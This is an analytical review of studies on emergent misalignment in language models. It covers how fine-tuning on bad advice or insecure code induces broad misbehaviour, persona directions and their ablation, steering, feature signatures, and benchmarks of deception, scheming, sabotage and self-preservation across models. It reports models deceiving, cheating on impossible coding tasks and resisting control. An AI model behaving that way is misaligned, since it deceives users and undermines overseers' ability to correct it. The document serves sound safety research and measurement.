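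Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a smaller effect in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from the most effective group of layers lowered its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. Removing the misalignment direction from all layers lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't reduce misalignment, and in the similar test by Li and colleagues described earlier, doing so increased it.

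Drake and Eberstadt also added a direction from one model to another that shared only its initial pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random directions. The direction evidently has some effect, but far less than fine-tuning on medical advice does. Askin and colleagues likewise found that one direction only partly reversed the misalignment in their artificial worlds.

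### Removing a persona subspace during training

In his own experiment, Nadaf removed several dimensions at once. These made up the persona subspace described earlier, the core shared by all four domains. He had extracted it from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, so he couldn't have fitted it to a misaligned model's behaviour.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
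|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | No removal: 27.7%; random subspace removed: 27.5% |
| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient during harmful fine-tuning | 26.6% | No removal: 26.7% |
| Add the persona direction to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% | Random vector added: no misalignment |

Removing the direction during training eliminated misaligned answers to all 83 groups of test questions, and the answers became more coherent. When Nadaf added the direction to the original model, misalignment rose as its strength increased, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. At the highest of these strengths, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight usual questions.

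The subspace overlaps with the direction that represents the model's ordinary assistant character, so removing the subspace might have changed that character instead. Nadaf repeated the experiment, removing only the part of the subspace that doesn't overlap with that direction, and the rate was still 0.0%.

The random subspace is a weak control because removing it leaves the model almost unchanged. A random eight-dimensional subspace contains, on average, only 8/5,120 (0.16%) of an activation's squared length. The persona subspace may carry much more of the model's normal activity, and Nadaf acknowledges that he didn't test a control subspace that carries a similar amount. The result shows that the choice of subspace matters, but removing another heavily used subspace might also have prevented misalignment.

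Removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's measure of how well the model had learned the harmful behaviour in its training domain fell from 0.902 to 0. He suggests that giving reckless advice in one domain may be part of the broader disposition. If so, narrow misalignment is hard to isolate because it depends on the same structure as broad misalignment.

Alternatively, the model may have lost the ability to represent bad characters at all. Nadaf had a test for this, asking a model to portray a capable bad character, but didn't run it on this model. He also measured the narrow and broad behaviours with the same alignment judge, so the narrow score had to fall once every answer became aligned. That fall therefore isn't separate evidence about what the removal did.

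Drake and Eberstadt found a different pattern for code. Nadaf reports that when they removed a persona direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code, broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept the narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction lowered misalignment only to 4.4%. Bad code may depend less on a bad character than reckless advice does, so it may be easier to separate from broad misalignment.

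Nadaf tested only one model and one fine-tuning method, so even if his interpretation is right for reckless advice in Qwen2.5-14B, it may not hold elsewhere.

### Other routes to misalignment

Removing the subspace worked much less well once a model had become misaligned. When Nadaf removed it only while the model was writing its answers, misalignment fell by 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). By then, the misalignment may have depended partly on activity outside the subspace. The removal may also have been incomplete, because Nadaf removed the subspace at three layers, whereas Soligo and colleagues removed their direction at every layer.

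Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training. First, he removed the part of the persona that was separate from the ability to portray a bad author, but this reduced that ability at least as much as it reduced the misalignment. Second, he subtracted the persona component from the fine-tuned weight changes, but it made up only 0.3% of those changes, and removing it had no clear benefit. Third, he edited the matrices that write to the residual stream so they could no longer write along the subspace. Adding the persona direction at the same strength as before still brought misalignment back, and about 97% of the structure had re-formed inside the subspace he had cleared.

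The three failures are not independent, because all the edits translated the activation subspace into weights in the same simple way. The resulting weight directions were largely unrelated to the ones that fine-tuning had changed, so a different translation might work. Nadaf also measured the results by the probabilities of fixed answers, rather than generating new answers for a judge to score.

Some attempts to block misalignment during training have failed because the model learned it another way. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) looked for internal features that increased misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduced it when weakened in the misaligned one. They then penalised changes to those features during fine-tuning. Nadaf reports that misalignment had returned by the second pass through the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu attribute this to rerouting through other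 features or layers. Nadaf also cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which a penalty on a trait direction led the model to represent the trait along other directions. His own experiment removed the subspace outright, and misalignment did not return on a second pass.

Subtracting a misalignment direction from a model's activations during training can make the model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this to a 7-billion-parameter model while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs. Subtracting random directions left the rate the same or lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt think training compensated for the subtraction by strengthening the persona. Ablation is less open to this compensation because it sets the activations' component along the direction to zero, however large it is.

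A model can also learn to write insecure code without moving towards the persona direction. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, the model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time and moved towards the persona direction. After full fine-tuning on the same data, it gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time and moved slightly away from that direction. Across their runs, full fine-tuning also taught the narrow coding behaviour better than low-rank training.

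This looks like narrow misalignment from harmful data alone, which the training tests described earlier rarely produced. But the eight test questions don't mention code, so they can't rule out the kind of conditional misalignment Dubiński and colleagues found. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made the model broadly misaligned, at a rate of about 22%.

### One structure, several dimensions

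Nadaf calls the persona subspace one object because removing it prevented misalignment everywhere and because the activations of models trained on different advice shift in nearly the same way. That doesn't make it one-dimensional, because he removed all its dimensions together. The misalignment rate would still have fallen to zero if one dimension controlled recklessness and another controlled hostility.

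A structure with several dimensions can also look one-dimensional. If every dataset increased recklessness and hostility in the same proportion, the two would always rise together. A dataset that increased them in a different proportion would reveal the second dimension. Advice datasets resemble one another, so they are poorly suited to finding such a difference.

Drake and Eberstadt argue that the persona is a structured subspace that different datasets use differently. They compared misalignment directions after "whitening" the activations, which gives less weight to directions along which activations already vary a lot. The cosine similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs among code, medicine, finance and sports. Code models from different training runs had cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs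 can't explain the low values.

The financial and sports directions are nearly orthogonal only after whitening, which reduces their cosine from 0.57 to 0.04. Much of what they share is therefore variation common to the model's activations in general. Ordinary ablation doesn't use whitening, so removing one of these directions would still remove about a third of the other's squared length (0.57² ≈ 0.32). This means two datasets can have largely distinct directions after whitening and still respond to the same ablation.

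### Counting dimensions with steering vectors

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many dimensions are needed. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and recorded how its activations on each coding request differed from the original model's. They then multiplied the average difference by three and added it to the original model's activations at four middle layers.

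The steered model gave coherent harmful answers to 23% of one set of harmful requests and 35% of another, somewhat more often than the fine-tuned model did. The original model refused nearly all of these requests. Steering with a vector from training on secure code did not have this effect. These tests measure compliance with harmful requests, not whether the model volunteers harmful answers to innocent questions.

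Cao and colleagues studied the number of dimensions by running a principal component analysis on the activation differences and building steering vectors from the first k components.

| Components used (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent harmful answers | 0% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 13.1% |

The effect grows and then levels off at ten, which resembles the pattern Wang, Miehling and colleagues look for. Cao and colleagues conclude that the harmful direction lies mostly within a low-dimensional subspace.

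But the experiment doesn't measure the number of dimensions, because the analysis first subtracted the average difference, the vector that had worked so well. Suppose the differences on three prompts are (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0). Subtracting their average, (5, 0), leaves variation only along (0, 1), which becomes the first component. Steering along that component would miss the average change completely, which may be why one component had no effect.

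Cao and colleagues also merged the k components into a single vector for each layer before steering, so every column of the table tests one direction per layer, and a larger k only changes which direction it is. The average difference, also one vector per layer, did better than the ten-component version, with rates of 23% and 34% in two reported tests with the same model, layers, strength and questions. The gap between those two results suggests that small differences in the table mean little.

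### The same attention heads in different models

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether models trained on different advice misbehave through the same components. Three attention heads were among the five most important in all three of their models. They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the same heads' outputs from the original model.

| Model | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
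|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The top heads contribute to the misalignment, especially in the financial and sports models, and replacing them didn't make the answers less coherent. But some misalignment remained in every model, so other components contribute too.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one model to another. They measured the heads' effect by the model's preference for fixed misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, the transplanted outputs restored 59% to 119% of the original effect. The medical model's outputs worked least well in the financial model, but most other swaps restored close to 100%.

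This is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap in head rankings, because outputs from one model could partly replace another's. It still doesn't establish a single dimension, because a head can write many different vectors, and a preference between fixed answers doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour each vector causes. The tests also used only nine prompts, and all three models learned from bad advice.

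### Features with different effects

The clearest causal evidence for several dimensions comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Their dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, and they picked the 1,000 that became most active after harmful fine-tuning. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

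All ten features could make GPT-4o misaligned and could reduce misalignment in models that were already misaligned. The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. In the experiments, the increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is the result that best fits the idea of a single dominant direction.

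Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire and sarcasm in fiction. Their directions are more similar than those of random features, but not identical. Ten features needn't mean ten dimensions, because an autoencoder can divide one broad concept into several overlapping features. The number of features also depends on the cutoff Wang and colleagues chose.

The features' effects are more informative than their number. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but didn't make it give more factually wrong answers, while steering with the satire feature did increase factual errors. This difference is hard to explain with one dimension, because two features that only increased general misalignment should have produced the same pattern of behaviour at different strengths. Nonlinear effects could account for some of the difference.

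Different training datasets also activated different combinations of features, which Wang and colleagues call signatures. Training on obviously wrong advice mainly activated features for satire and sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd or satirical answers. Training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement, and those models were less likely to recommend anything illegal. Insecure code had the most unusual signature. Models trained on it were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

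The evidence linking a dataset's signature to its models' behaviour is partly correlational. Wang and colleagues trained only one model per dataset for the comparison of satirical answers. They also attribute some of the difference between code and advice to how they generated the data. No fine-tuned model behaved quite like GPT-4o steered with any single feature, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthens several features, in proportions that depend on the data.

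## Behaviour profiles of fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues found that different datasets strengthen different mixtures of features, so the resulting models should differ in what they do wrong as well as how often. Domingues and colleagues looked for such differences on a much larger scale with EMERGE, their benchmark of eight behaviours. They found that the eight behaviours mostly increase together, but that fine-tuned models with the same overall score often differ a lot on at least one of them.

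### How EMERGE measures a profile

The eight behaviours are hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, dangerous content, abusive content, anti-human attitudes (such as rejecting human oversight) and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The researchers took 3,202 test items from existing benchmarks, about 400 for each behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, separately on each of 13 harmful datasets. These include insecure code, bad medical advice, wrong mathematics, wrong answers about subjects such as cars and law, and datasets that directly train sycophancy, hallucination or malice. All 104 fine-tunes used the same LoRA settings and a single random seed.

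To keep the training domain out of the results, the researchers labelled every test item by subject and, for each fine-tune, dropped the items whose subject matched its training data. A request for malware, for example, doesn't count for a model trained on insecure code. They also dropped a behaviour if the dataset trained it directly or if fewer than 100 items remained. The sycophancy, hallucination and malice datasets cover so many subjects that their fine-tunes have scores for only five behaviours.

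Each behaviour's shift compares its rate before fine-tuning, r, with its rate afterwards, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

The shift is the rise in a behaviour's rate as a fraction of the largest rise possible. A rate that goes from 0% to 20% has a shift of 0.2, while one that goes from 60% to 80% has a shift of 0.5. The scaling matters most for deception because the original models already denied something true 40% to 70% of the time when the test items pressured them to.

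For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls, so the content of the answers caused most of the change. In the controls, deception fell by 0.114, while the other seven behaviours each moved by less than 0.03.

Insecure code was the only dataset without a matched control. It was compared instead with secure code written for mostly different prompts. Training Ministral 3 14B on that secure code produced a shift of 0.275, far larger than any other control did, so some of the model's response to insecure code may come from training on code in general.

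### How much the usual score misses

Domingues and colleagues also asked every fine-tuned model the eight questions that most papers use. The resulting misalignment score was a good guide to severity. Its rank correlation with the average shift across behaviours was 0.84. But it left 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained, and a longer set of 56 questions still left 35.8% unexplained.

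Some of that unexplained variation could come from a flaw in the score rather than a second dimension, since a better measure of severity would explain more. Comparing fine-tunes with similar scores is more informative. The researchers examined 1,317 pairs whose scores were within 0.05 of each other. The median difference in average shift within a pair was only 0.041, so the two models' severity was about the same. But the largest difference on any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

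Profiles with one fixed shape would produce much smaller gaps. Deception had the largest average shift of the eight behaviours, at 0.429, about 1.8 times the overall average. If every profile had the same shape, a difference of 0.041 in severity would mean a difference of about 0.08 in deception and less in every other behaviour. The typical gap of 0.28 is more than three times that.

It is also four times the gap of 0.07 between measurements of the same fine-tune on different random samples of the test items. But that gap doesn't include variation between training runs. With only one seed, nobody knows how much two fine-tunes of the same model on the same data would differ.

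The largest gap was in deception for 63% of the pairs that differed by more than 0.20, and in discrimination for another 21%. The usual score explained 28% of the variation in deception, compared with 79% for anti-human attitudes. Profiles were more alike at high scores. Five fine-tunes that scored between 0.45 and 0.48 had much the same profile, perhaps because a model that is misaligned on almost everything has less room to differ from others like it.

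### Where the figure of 1.63 comes from

The strongest evidence for a single dimension comes from a principal component analysis of the 104 profiles. The first component accounted for 77.5% of the variance, the second for 9.8% and the third for 4.1%. All eight behaviours had positive weights on the first component. The participation ratio was 1.63, compared with an average of 7.38 when the researchers shuffled the data to break any link between behaviours.

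We can nearly reproduce the 1.63 from those three shares. They leave 8.6% of the variance, or 1.72% each if the other five components share it equally. For shares that add up to 1, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of their squares:

1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + 5 × 0.0172²) = 1 / 0.6134 ≈ 1.63

The first term makes up 0.601 of the 0.613, so the ratio mostly reflects the size of the first component. It depends only slightly on how the remaining 22.5% of the variation is distributed: the ratio would be 1.54 if all of it lay in one other component and 1.65 if it were spread evenly over seven.

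The analysis gives each behaviour a variance of 1, so the total variance is 8, of which the second component accounts for 0.78. Deception has a weight of 0.86 on this component, so the component accounts for 0.86² × 0.78, or about 58%, of the variance in deception. The first component can then account for at most 42% of it, and must account for an average of about 83% of the variance in the other seven behaviours. The profiles look close to one-dimensional for those seven, while deception varies largely on its own. CBRN dominates the third component and has the lowest correlation with the average shift, at 0.59. Deception is next at 0.65, and the others range from 0.74 to 0.92.

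That pattern fits a general factor with trait-specific parts better than it fits a single dimension or several independent mechanisms. But it depends on a step the researchers took before the analysis.

### What centring by dataset removes

That step was the centring described earlier, in which Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average profile from the profiles of the fine-tunes trained on it. Centring removes the differences between the datasets' average profiles, which are the evidence on whether different data cause different kinds of misalignment.

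In this made-up example, dataset X mostly causes recklessness and dataset Y mostly causes deceit. Model 1 is slightly more susceptible to both than model 2.

| Dataset and model | Recklessness | Deceit | Recklessness, centred | Deceit, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| X, model 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Y, model 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Y, model 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

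The two behaviours have a correlation of −0.6 before centring and exactly 1 afterwards. Centring leaves only the difference between the models, so the centred data have a participation ratio of 1 even though the datasets cause opposite kinds of misbehaviour.

Something similar may have happened in the real data, because the eight models differ enormously in how much they changed. These are their average shifts over the 13 datasets, with four of the eight behaviours:

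| Model | All behaviours | Hallucination | Dangerous content | Discrimination | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.643 | 0.698 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.275 | 0.333 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.320 | 0.172 | 0.245 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.083 | 0.207 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0.105 | 0.224 | 0.583 |
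| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.262 | 0.088 | 0.170 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.005 |

The models also rank in much the same order whichever dataset they are fine-tuned on, with an average rank correlation of 0.80 between datasets. Ministral is therefore usually above a dataset's average on every behaviour, and Qwen3.8 is usually below it. This consistency alone would produce a large first component. In a principal component analysis of just the eight rows of model averages on all eight behaviours, the first component accounts for about 87% of the variance.

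So the general factor may largely measure how strongly a model responds to this kind of fine-tuning. Qwen3.8's weak response may have nothing to do with misalignment. Three-quarters of its layers mix information between tokens without ordinary attention, and the researchers suggest that the adapters couldn't alter that part of the model. A model that barely changes has a shift of about zero on every behaviour, which strengthens the correlations among them.

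Deception's correlations with the other seven behaviours depend heavily on the two extreme models. Across the other six models, deception's average shift correlates with those of the other behaviours at −0.52 to 0.19, while those seven still rise together, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.97. Using raw changes in rates instead of the scaled shift gives deception a range of −0.35 to 0.45. Six averages are too few for precise estimates, but they don't show that models which become more toxic or hallucinate more also become more deceptive. The clearest case is Gemma 4 31B, whose deception rose about as much as Qwen3 8B's on the scaled measure, while its other behaviours barely changed.

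The other seven behaviours still mostly rose together, rather than one model becoming prone to hallucination and another to abuse. The controls barely changed, so this isn't just a tendency to change under any training. But the shared rise doesn't show whether harmful data work through one mechanism or several, because in either case a model that learns more from the data would show more of whatever they cause.

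The uncentred results show differences between datasets. Models trained on insecure code and on wrong mathematics both scored 0.00 on the usual eight questions, but the insecure-code models shifted by an average of 0.18 in discrimination and the mathematics models by an average of 0.31 in deception. Deception had the largest shift for nine of the 13 datasets but not for the other four, so the average profiles don't all have the same shape. Wang and colleagues likewise found dataset-specific feature signatures. However, Domingues and colleagues report a participation ratio only for the centred data, so there is no figure for how many dimensions separate the datasets.

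The small number of models also limits the result. If the first component mainly reflects differences between models, the relevant sample size is eight models, not 104 fine-tunes. The eight models aren't independent either, since three are Gemmas and three are Qwens.

### Is deception really separate?

Deception and CBRN stand out partly because they are hard to measure. The two judges' agreement with human labels was lowest for CBRN (a kappa of 0.30 for both judges, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and next lowest for deception (0.44 and 0.36). The average over all eight behaviours was about 0.6. These estimates come from only about 22 answers per behaviour, labelled by one person.

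Random mistakes by the judges can't explain much of deception's separate variation, since they would mostly cancel out over hundreds of items with ten answers each. But if the judges consistently counted some other change as deception, such as a new habit of giving short, confident answers, the second component could be measuring that habit. The CBRN result is weaker still, because no model had an average CBRN shift above 0.176, and using correlations gives these small shifts as much influence as larger shifts in other behaviours.

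The link between deception and general severity also seems to depend on the training data. Among the eight models trained on wrong science answers, deception had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average shift. The correlation was 0.12 for bad medical advice and −0.19 for insecure code. With eight models per dataset, some of this variation must be due to chance. If the differences are real, though, no fixed set of loadings could describe all the datasets, and even a general factor with a separate component for deception would be too simple.

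The EMERGE benchmark's categories may not be the natural ones. Its sycophancy category includes agreeing with a user's wrong answer, matching the user's politics, and abandoning a correct answer when the user asks if the model is sure. Fine-tuned models became more likely to do the first two but not the third, which shifted by 0.005.

### Training on dark personality traits

Another way to find out which traits change together is to train one trait at a time. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, did this with three human personality traits: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity) and psychopathy (callousness). For each trait, they trained models to answer psychologists' questionnaires as someone with the highest possible score would. The datasets had only 36 items for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64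 for psychopathy. For the OpenAI models, they used 44 of the psychopathy items because the company's usage policies ruled out the rest.

They made eight fine-tunes of each of seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The eight include a combined version and versions trained on the opposite answers. They tested these on a different questionnaire, 20 moral dilemmas, and a set of choices about lying to another person for gain. The table shows changes from the original models. The trait and empathy scores run from 1 to 5, and the harmful choices are those that are wrong under both rule-based and outcome-based ethics.

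| Trained trait | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Cognitive empathy | Harmful choices | Selfish lies (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 | +0.01 | +32 points | +0.40 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 | +0.22 | +28 points | +0.50 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 | +0.54 | +18 points | +0.59 |

Training on any one of the three traits raised all three. The first two rows are almost perfectly rank-one on these traits, since Machiavellian training changed each score about 1.2 times as much as psychopathic training did. The two therefore differed almost only in the size of their effect. Narcissistic training raised the traits in different proportions. Scaling the first row to match its Machiavellianism score predicts a rise of 0.69 in narcissism, but the actual rise was 1.04.

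The other tests separate the traits further. Narcissistic training caused the smallest rise in harmful choices but the largest rises in selfish lies and in cognitive empathy, the ability to recognise what other people feel. A single severity score with fixed loadings couldn't explain why the three kinds of training rank in opposite orders on harm and on lying.

The evidence for that reversal is uneven. The difference in lying between narcissistic and Machiavellian models is 0.19, and its standard error would be about 0.2 even if all five test runs on each of the seven models were independent, which they aren't. The difference in harmful choices is clearer, and the difference in cognitive empathy is the clearest. But reading other people's feelings well isn't misbehaviour, so the empathy difference shows a second dimension of personality rather than of misalignment.

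The type of training accounted for about 5% of the variation in honesty that benefits someone else, compared with 21% to 68% for the other measures.

Lulla and colleagues also tested 318 people and found similar patterns, including a link between narcissism and cognitive empathy. They suggest that the models learned these personality structures from human writing, but there are simpler reasons for the traits to rise together. The questionnaires overlap. Those for narcissism and psychopathy both include an item about finding it easy to manipulate people, which is a Machiavellian trait. The researchers also used a system prompt that told the models to simulate personality profiles for psychological research, and a model following it could produce human-like correlations by playing a character it recognises. The results show that dark traits can rise together in a fine-tuned model. However,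 the training data name the traits so directly that the results are weaker evidence about how training on bad car advice or insecure code affects other behaviour.

### Training on good behaviour

If harmful fine-tuning moves a model along one general axis, training on good behaviour might move it back along the same axis. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tests how widely good behaviour spreads. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Realistic conversations made up 5% of the training data, and in these they rewarded 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training.

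All seven tested traits improved, by 0.14 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this isn't evidence of a common factor because the model was trained on all seven. The results on 53 separate evaluations are more relevant, and the trained model did better on 44 of them and significantly worse on only three. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations gave no significant improvement on the evaluations that were checked, so the gains came from what was rewarded rather than from the conversations.

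In another run, the extra conversations were only about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For instance, its score for not cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Good behaviour therefore spreads across subjects much as misalignment does. But a good answer about health has to be truthful, cautious and fair at once, so the experiment trained many traits in one domain. Showing that the traits themselves are linked would have required rewarding one trait and checking whether the others improved.

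Some of the improvement was also just more refusals. The researchers compared the two models again on the prompts that neither of them refused:

| Evaluation | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, beneficial training | Change in score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2.7% | 5.1% | +0.228 |
| Not cheating on impossible code | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Truthfulness | 2.1% | 3.2% | +0.167 |
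| Honest use of tools | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| General misalignment | 13.7% | 17.1% | +0.023 |
| Not scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |
| Honesty in written reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | −0.003 |

The last three rows show little or no gain. The ordinary model already scored 0.86 on general misalignment, so it may have had little room to improve there, but it scored only 0.55 on scheming and 0.61 on honesty in its reasoning. The table may slightly understate the benefit of beneficial training, because it leaves out every prompt where the model switched from deceiving to refusing, and refusing is sometimes the right response. Still, fairness and truthfulness in conversation improved a lot, while scores on two tests of deception did not. Deception was also the behaviour that fitted the common pattern worst in EMERGE, but the tests differ too much for this to count as a replication.

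Jagadeesh and colleagues then used bad medical advice to fine-tune both the beneficial model and a version of it from before reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
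| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving health advice, but the beneficial model showed far less damage in other areas. It ended up closer to narrow misalignment than models usually do after training on harmful data alone. The ratio of broad to narrow harm can therefore depend on a model's earlier training as well as on the harmful data.

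The researchers point out that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. The general evaluations may also have missed the kind of conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.

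## General factors across released models, and what a factor can prove

The fine-tuning experiments above modify a single model, whereas Petrova and Burden found their general factor by comparing released models. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what such a factor proves, and most of their arguments also apply to language models.

### One large factor in 24 models

Petrova and Burden's 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility and scheming. Many scenarios add pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help with the financial projections for a business that spends $150 to win each customer and earns back about $60. If the model objects, the user points out that Uber lost money for years, and then mentions having raised $2 million for an earlier company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation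 from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). Its scores correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of 50 conversations.

In a principal component analysis of the standardised scores, the first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second explained 7.8%. These shares imply a participation ratio between 2.5 and 2.7, compared with 1.63 for the eight behaviours in EMERGE. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average was 0.54.

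Thirty-six of the 37 behaviours had positive loadings on the first component, but the loadings varied a great deal:

| Behaviour | Loading | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 2.96 | 1.28 and 4.96 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 0.928 | 3.12 | 1.32 and 5.00 |
| Privacy protection | 0.809 | 2.56 | 1.22 and 5.00 |
| Prefill attacks | 0.493 | 3.17 | 1.80 and 4.76 |
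| Corrigibility | 0.468 | 4.60 | 4.22 and 4.94 |
| Evaluation awareness | 0.365 | 4.83 | 4.40 and 5.00 |

Most of the low loadings may be weak evidence about alignment, because nearly every model did well on corrigibility and evaluation awareness, which leaves few differences for the factor to explain. But models differed widely on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, and the general factor explains only about a quarter of that variance (0.493² ≈ 0.24). Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the highest overall score, averaged 4.88 on safety but only 3.36 on prefill attacks. Much of the variation in resistance to these attacks therefore seems to be separate from the general factor.

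Self-preservation, the exception noted earlier, had a loading of −0.113, which is too small to show a relationship. It accounts for about 1% of the variance in self-preservation, and with 24 models, two unrelated measures often have a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. A high score on these scenarios means that the model accepts human control, for example by supporting a kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that models which do better elsewhere do slightly worse at accepting control. Petrova and Burden read it the other way, as a sign that better-aligned models show less self-preservation, and they discuss a possible tension between pursuing goals and accepting shutdown.

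### How strong is the statistical evidence?

The analysis has fewer models than behaviours, which Petrova and Burden name as its main limitation. This means that standard checks on whether a sample is large enough for factor analysis don't work, and the loadings could change with a different set of models. But the first component is far too large to be an accident of sample size. Its eigenvalue was 22.28, while random data of the same size gave a largest eigenvalue above 5.34 only 5% of the time.

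The evidence that there is *only* one factor is weaker. The second eigenvalue, about 2.9, fell below the threshold of 5.34. But the first component explained most of the variance, and the second explained about a fifth of the rest (7.8/39.8), whereas the threshold corresponds to only 14% of the total variance in random data. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that 24 models are too few to rule out a modest second dimension.

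Petrova and Burden also cite a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978, a measure of how consistently a set of scores agree. For k standardised scores with an average correlation of r, alpha is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, this gives 0.978, so alpha adds no information beyond the average correlation. Alpha can also be high when there are two factors. If 18 behaviours correlated at 0.8 with one another, the other 19 did the same, and the two groups were uncorrelated, alpha would still be 0.96.

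Some of the behaviours are near-duplicates, which makes the first component larger. The list includes deception, strategic deception, deception resistance and lying by omission, and also privacy and privacy protection. Scores for deception and strategic deception correlated at 0.932. A study that split sycophancy into six behaviours and left deception as one could produce a different first component from the same models.

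The judge may also have contributed. Claude Opus 4.5 and the human raters usually agreed on scores but often gave different reasons. Their agreement on specific failures was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. If the judge partly scored a general impression of each answer, models that write more careful-sounding answers would score better on every behaviour.

Capability is another possible source of the factor. Across the 19 models scored on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the general factor correlated with capability at 0.72, or about 52% shared variance. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

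Capability probably doesn't explain the whole factor. Take two typical behaviours with a correlation of 0.54, which implies a loading of about 0.73 for each. If capability affects them only through the general factor, each has a correlation of about 0.53 with capability (0.72 × 0.73). The standard correction for a third variable then gives

(0.54 − 0.53²) / (1 − 0.53²) ≈ 0.36

So the behaviours would still go together among equally capable models, but noticeably less.

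### Differences between models and changes within one

Petrova and Burden draw two practical lessons from the factor: evaluators might test a few well-chosen behaviours and infer the others, and training on one behaviour might improve others. The first requires only that the same correlations hold in new models. The second is a causal claim about what happens inside a model, which correlations across released models can't establish.

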